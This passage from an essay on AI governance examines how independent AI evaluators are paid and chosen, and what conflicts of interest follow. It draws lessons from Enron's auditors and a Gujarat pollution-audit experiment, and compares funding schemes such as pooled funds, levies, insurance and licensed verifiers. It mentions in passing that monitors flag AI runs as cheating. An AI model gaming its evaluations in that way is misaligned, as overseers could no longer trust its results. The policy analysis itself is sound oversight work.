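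Enron didn't need to threaten anyone for this to happen, because Andersen could work out what the client was worth. The consulting fees gave Andersen more to lose, but $25 million a year for the audit alone would have been worth keeping. Enron is a single case, remembered because it ended so badly, but credit ratings provide some broader evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

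AI evaluators can also sell a developer more than one service. Epoch AI does so with its commissioned research, and Apollo Research may do so with its monitoring software. Large consultancies are entering the field too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture, METR and SecureBio among the company's evaluators. A consultancy of Accenture's size may well have other business with AI developers, which would put it in a similar position to Andersen. Anthropic also says in the update that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates.

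After Enron, the US Congress created a nonprofit body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though, and Congress didn't adopt a recommendation from three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies change auditors regularly.

### Dependence without payment

METR takes no fees from developers, but they give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a dispute with a developer ended that access, METR's open research could suffer along with its assessments.

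METR describes this problem in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, an improvement on some earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but each could also remove or anonymize its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

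Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. A company that expected a bad result could have avoided publicity by leaving early, and METR would have lost the staff time it had already put in.

METR offered the silent exit partly because it needs good working relationships with developers. For the same reason, it was slow to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is usually good practice. The lack of comparisons is a more serious loss for research. An evaluator with no relationships to protect would probably want to publish such comparisons, as FAR.AI did with four public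 models.

Later in 2026, METR got deeper access and more freedom to explain what it had left out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data. At the budget model's illustrative cost of $400,000 per staff-year, the work, a little over half a staff-year, would have cost METR's donors roughly $210,000.

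Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

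This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. But other researchers can't check the reasoning or build on it, so the same staff time yields less open research.

The terms also varied between projects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, a veto can influence an evaluator even if the client never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing.

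### Do evaluators serve the developers?

Critics argue that evaluators in this position end up serving the companies they assess. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The developer can cite the evaluator's name as a sign that it takes safety seriously, while the evaluator gives up some control over what it says. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also warn that an evaluator can come to rely on one company's contracts, that staff who came from a developer may still own its shares, and that others may hope to work there later.

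The main reply is that cooperation produces evidence nobody could get otherwise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the organization's deep access and broad analysis let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. An evaluator that uses only public models can write whatever it likes, but it can't see how a company uses its unreleased models or how well the company monitors them.

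Evaluators with access have also published criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticized the small sample and question framing in the company's survey of how staff used its models. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. This is a fairly good sign, since Anthropic could have punished the criticism by refusing access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of that visit, again disagreed with the company on one point.

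But these examples come from one developer, and readers can't see the criticism that evaluators decided not to make. Critics are probably right that METR's access depends on staying on reasonable terms with developers, though the access is probably still worth having, as METR says. The two sides would have much less to disagree about if developers couldn't choose their evaluators or withdraw access.

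### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who hires and pays an outside inspector comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

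Under the old rules, factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules otherwise looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical factory cost about $800. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

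Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution control board to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 factories under the new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to accept them.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900. This covered the cost of the work and left a small margin.
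- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements, or back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks on some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

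Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

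The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely, but 39% of auditors' readings for suspended particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where they had been randomly assigned, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial, but changing the incentives made a large difference in Gujarat.

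Factories under the new system also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research center that promotes such experiments, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from cuts in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so factories just over the limit had little reason to change, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

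The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The researchers doubt higher pay alone would have worked, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. They also doubt central payment would have helped much if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

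Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat acted on the results. J-PAL reports that since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state and factories have paid a fixed price.

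### Applying it to AI

Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants, while only a few evaluators can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A lottery between two of them would still prevent the developer from always picking the more lenient one. But an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, especially if it works inside the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the work is that complex. A developer would also have to trust its secrets to an evaluator it didn't choose, whereas OpenAI currently approves each person Transluce sends.

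Back-checks would be even harder because two evaluators may get different results from the same model if their software differs, whereas two laboratories can measure the same pollutant in the same way. A second evaluator could more easily repeat narrow parts of the work, such as rerunning the same prompts or reviewing a sample of the runs that a monitor had flagged as cheating. Regulators could at least use these narrower checks to find evaluators that skip work or ignore clear failures.

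These checks would take staff from the same small pool. If evaluators had to repeat a fifth of each other's contract work, the evaluator in the budget model that couldn't hire might lose another two staff-years, leaving 12 for research.

The fixed fee matters even more for open research. Gujarat's $900 fee was about 12.5% more than the $800 cost of an audit at a typical factory. With the same margin, an evaluator whose staff-year costs $400,000 would charge $450,000, compared with $600,000 in the budget model. Ten staff-years of contracts would then leave a surplus of $500,000, enough to pay for 1.25 staff-years of research instead of five. A regulator trying to keep audits cheap could easily set the fee too low to leave any surplus. A fixed fee could therefore make an evaluator more independent but leave it with less money for research.

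### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Several proposals would change who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, or both. The table compares them with an ordinary contract.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Money for open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | The evaluator's surplus |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Research grants, if the fund offers them |
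| Levy | A public body | Developers, by law | Any share the law reserves for research |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator, perhaps by lottery | Developer, at a fixed price | A surplus limited by the price |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | Whatever insurers choose to finance |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Developer | The evaluator's surplus |
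| Revenue cap | Developer | Developer, up to the cap | Mostly other income |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund; developers choose whom to admit | Donors | Direct support |

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that selects and pays evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to the average audit fee of a large US company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for evaluators, rotate those that worked with a single company, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could organize the first contributions.

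Even one company's contribution would be large for this field. At $400,000 per staff-year, $10 million would pay for 25 people for a year and $50 million for 125, while METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026. The fund would soon have trouble finding enough qualified people. It could spend some of the money on training more of them, or on developing new tests before anyone needed them. But the proposal is mainly about assessments and reserves nothing for open research. A tenth of a $50 million contribution could support 12 or 13 researchers for a year without a client.

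The basis for contributions needs some work, because a developer that rents its computing records most of the cost as an ordinary expense rather than capital spending, and so might pay far less than a competitor that builds its own data centers. A voluntary fund could also face the same pressure as a single evaluator, since a company could stop contributing if the fund's assessors kept embarrassing it. Tlaie works at SaferAI, which does assessment work and might receive money from such a fund, but that is no reason to reject the idea.

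**A levy** would be compulsory, so developers could not opt out. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee based on net income would collect little from a developer that was losing money, so a charge based on revenue or computing use might work better for AI. Governments could spend part of the money on research grants and the rest on assessments. But evaluators would then depend on a public body for both, and a government could cut them off if it disliked their findings or wanted the money for something else.

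**Assignment by a regulator.** Under Gujarat's current system, the regulator assigns auditors but companies still pay them. Of all these arrangements, assignment by a regulator is the easiest to combine with guaranteed access, because the regulator can also order the company to admit the evaluator and set how long the evaluator stays. The regulator would still have to enforce that order. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of factories submitted no audit report in a given year, under either system, although the law allowed the state to close them for it. Some of these factories may not have been eligible or may have shut down. The EU's Code of Practice and Illinois's audit law both let the developer choose its evaluator, though the Illinois law bars financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the result.

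**Insurance.** The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law should make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would have its own capital at stake and could lose a lot of it by hiring a careless evaluator, so it would have a better reason than the developer to want an accurate assessment. Steam boiler insurance is an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organizations, which now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

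Insurers can learn what makes boilers dangerous because boilers explode fairly often and independently of each other, but the worst AI accidents might be unprecedented and affect many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie recognize this difficulty and argue that developers would need clear legal liability before insurance could work. An insurer also loses nothing beyond the limit of its policy. If a policy covered $1 billion and an accident caused $100 billion in damage, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss, so it would have too little reason to pay for tests of the worst risks. It might spend more on common problems such as fraud or data theft. Insurers could finance open research that helped all of them set prices, as they once supported Underwriters Laboratories, but they would probably keep their best risk data private.

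**Licensed private verifiers.** Under these proposals, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organizations to certify developers that meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this "regulatory markets". Dean Ball supports a version that the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

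According to the Institute for Law and AI, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A failed California bill would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits.

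The institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these frameworks. Gujarat's old system supports the objection. Its auditors also needed official certification, which they could lose for false reports, and had to change clients after three years, yet they misreported nearly a third of the readings. Licensing would probably work better if regulators checked the verifiers' work and actually withdrew licenses. Licensing might also increase demand for research, because a verifier that sets its own standards has to keep up with new models. But verifiers competing on price would have little money left for research that their competitors could use.

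**Revenue caps.** A cap such as FAR.AI's helps an evaluator survive losing its developer clients, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and controls its access. A cap may also leave individual teams under pressure to keep a client. Enron supplied well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so Andersen would have easily met a 10% limit, but the office and partners who handled Enron depended on it far more.

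Limiting each client's share of revenue might do less harm to research than limiting all developers' combined share. The evaluator in the budget model has $8 million in donations. If developers together could supply only 10% of its revenue, it could earn about $890,000 from them. If each developer could supply up to 15%, four equal clients could pay it the full $6 million, and losing any one would cost it $1.5 million, or about 11% of its revenue. Under either rule, an evaluator would do well to track how much individual teams depend on one client.

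**Philanthropy.** Donations are the simplest way to pay for open research, because a foundation can fund work on a question that no developer, insurer or regulator wants to ask. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A few foundations already supply much of the money, so evaluators may hesitate to contradict a major donor's views about AI risk. Donors also can't force a developer to give evaluators access.

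AVERI, which doesn't carry out audits itself, relies on donations. Fortune reported that these include gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from executives. METR refuses gifts from current employees. A looser rule may be acceptable for AVERI because it doesn't judge particular companies, but the standards it proposes could still affect the value of those employees' shares.

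Brundage, who founded AVERI, and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between developers and audit organizations. They also call for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. To enforce the rules, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

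The same paper recommends a separate program to develop auditing methods that aren't yet possible, paid for by philanthropists, governments and developers. Researchers in such a program wouldn't have to win an audit contract first or finish their work before a model's release. Developers would still provide some of the money, so the program would need rules to keep them from choosing all the research questions. It would also need many of the same people as audits do, so unless it trained new ones, evaluators could have even fewer staff for assessments.
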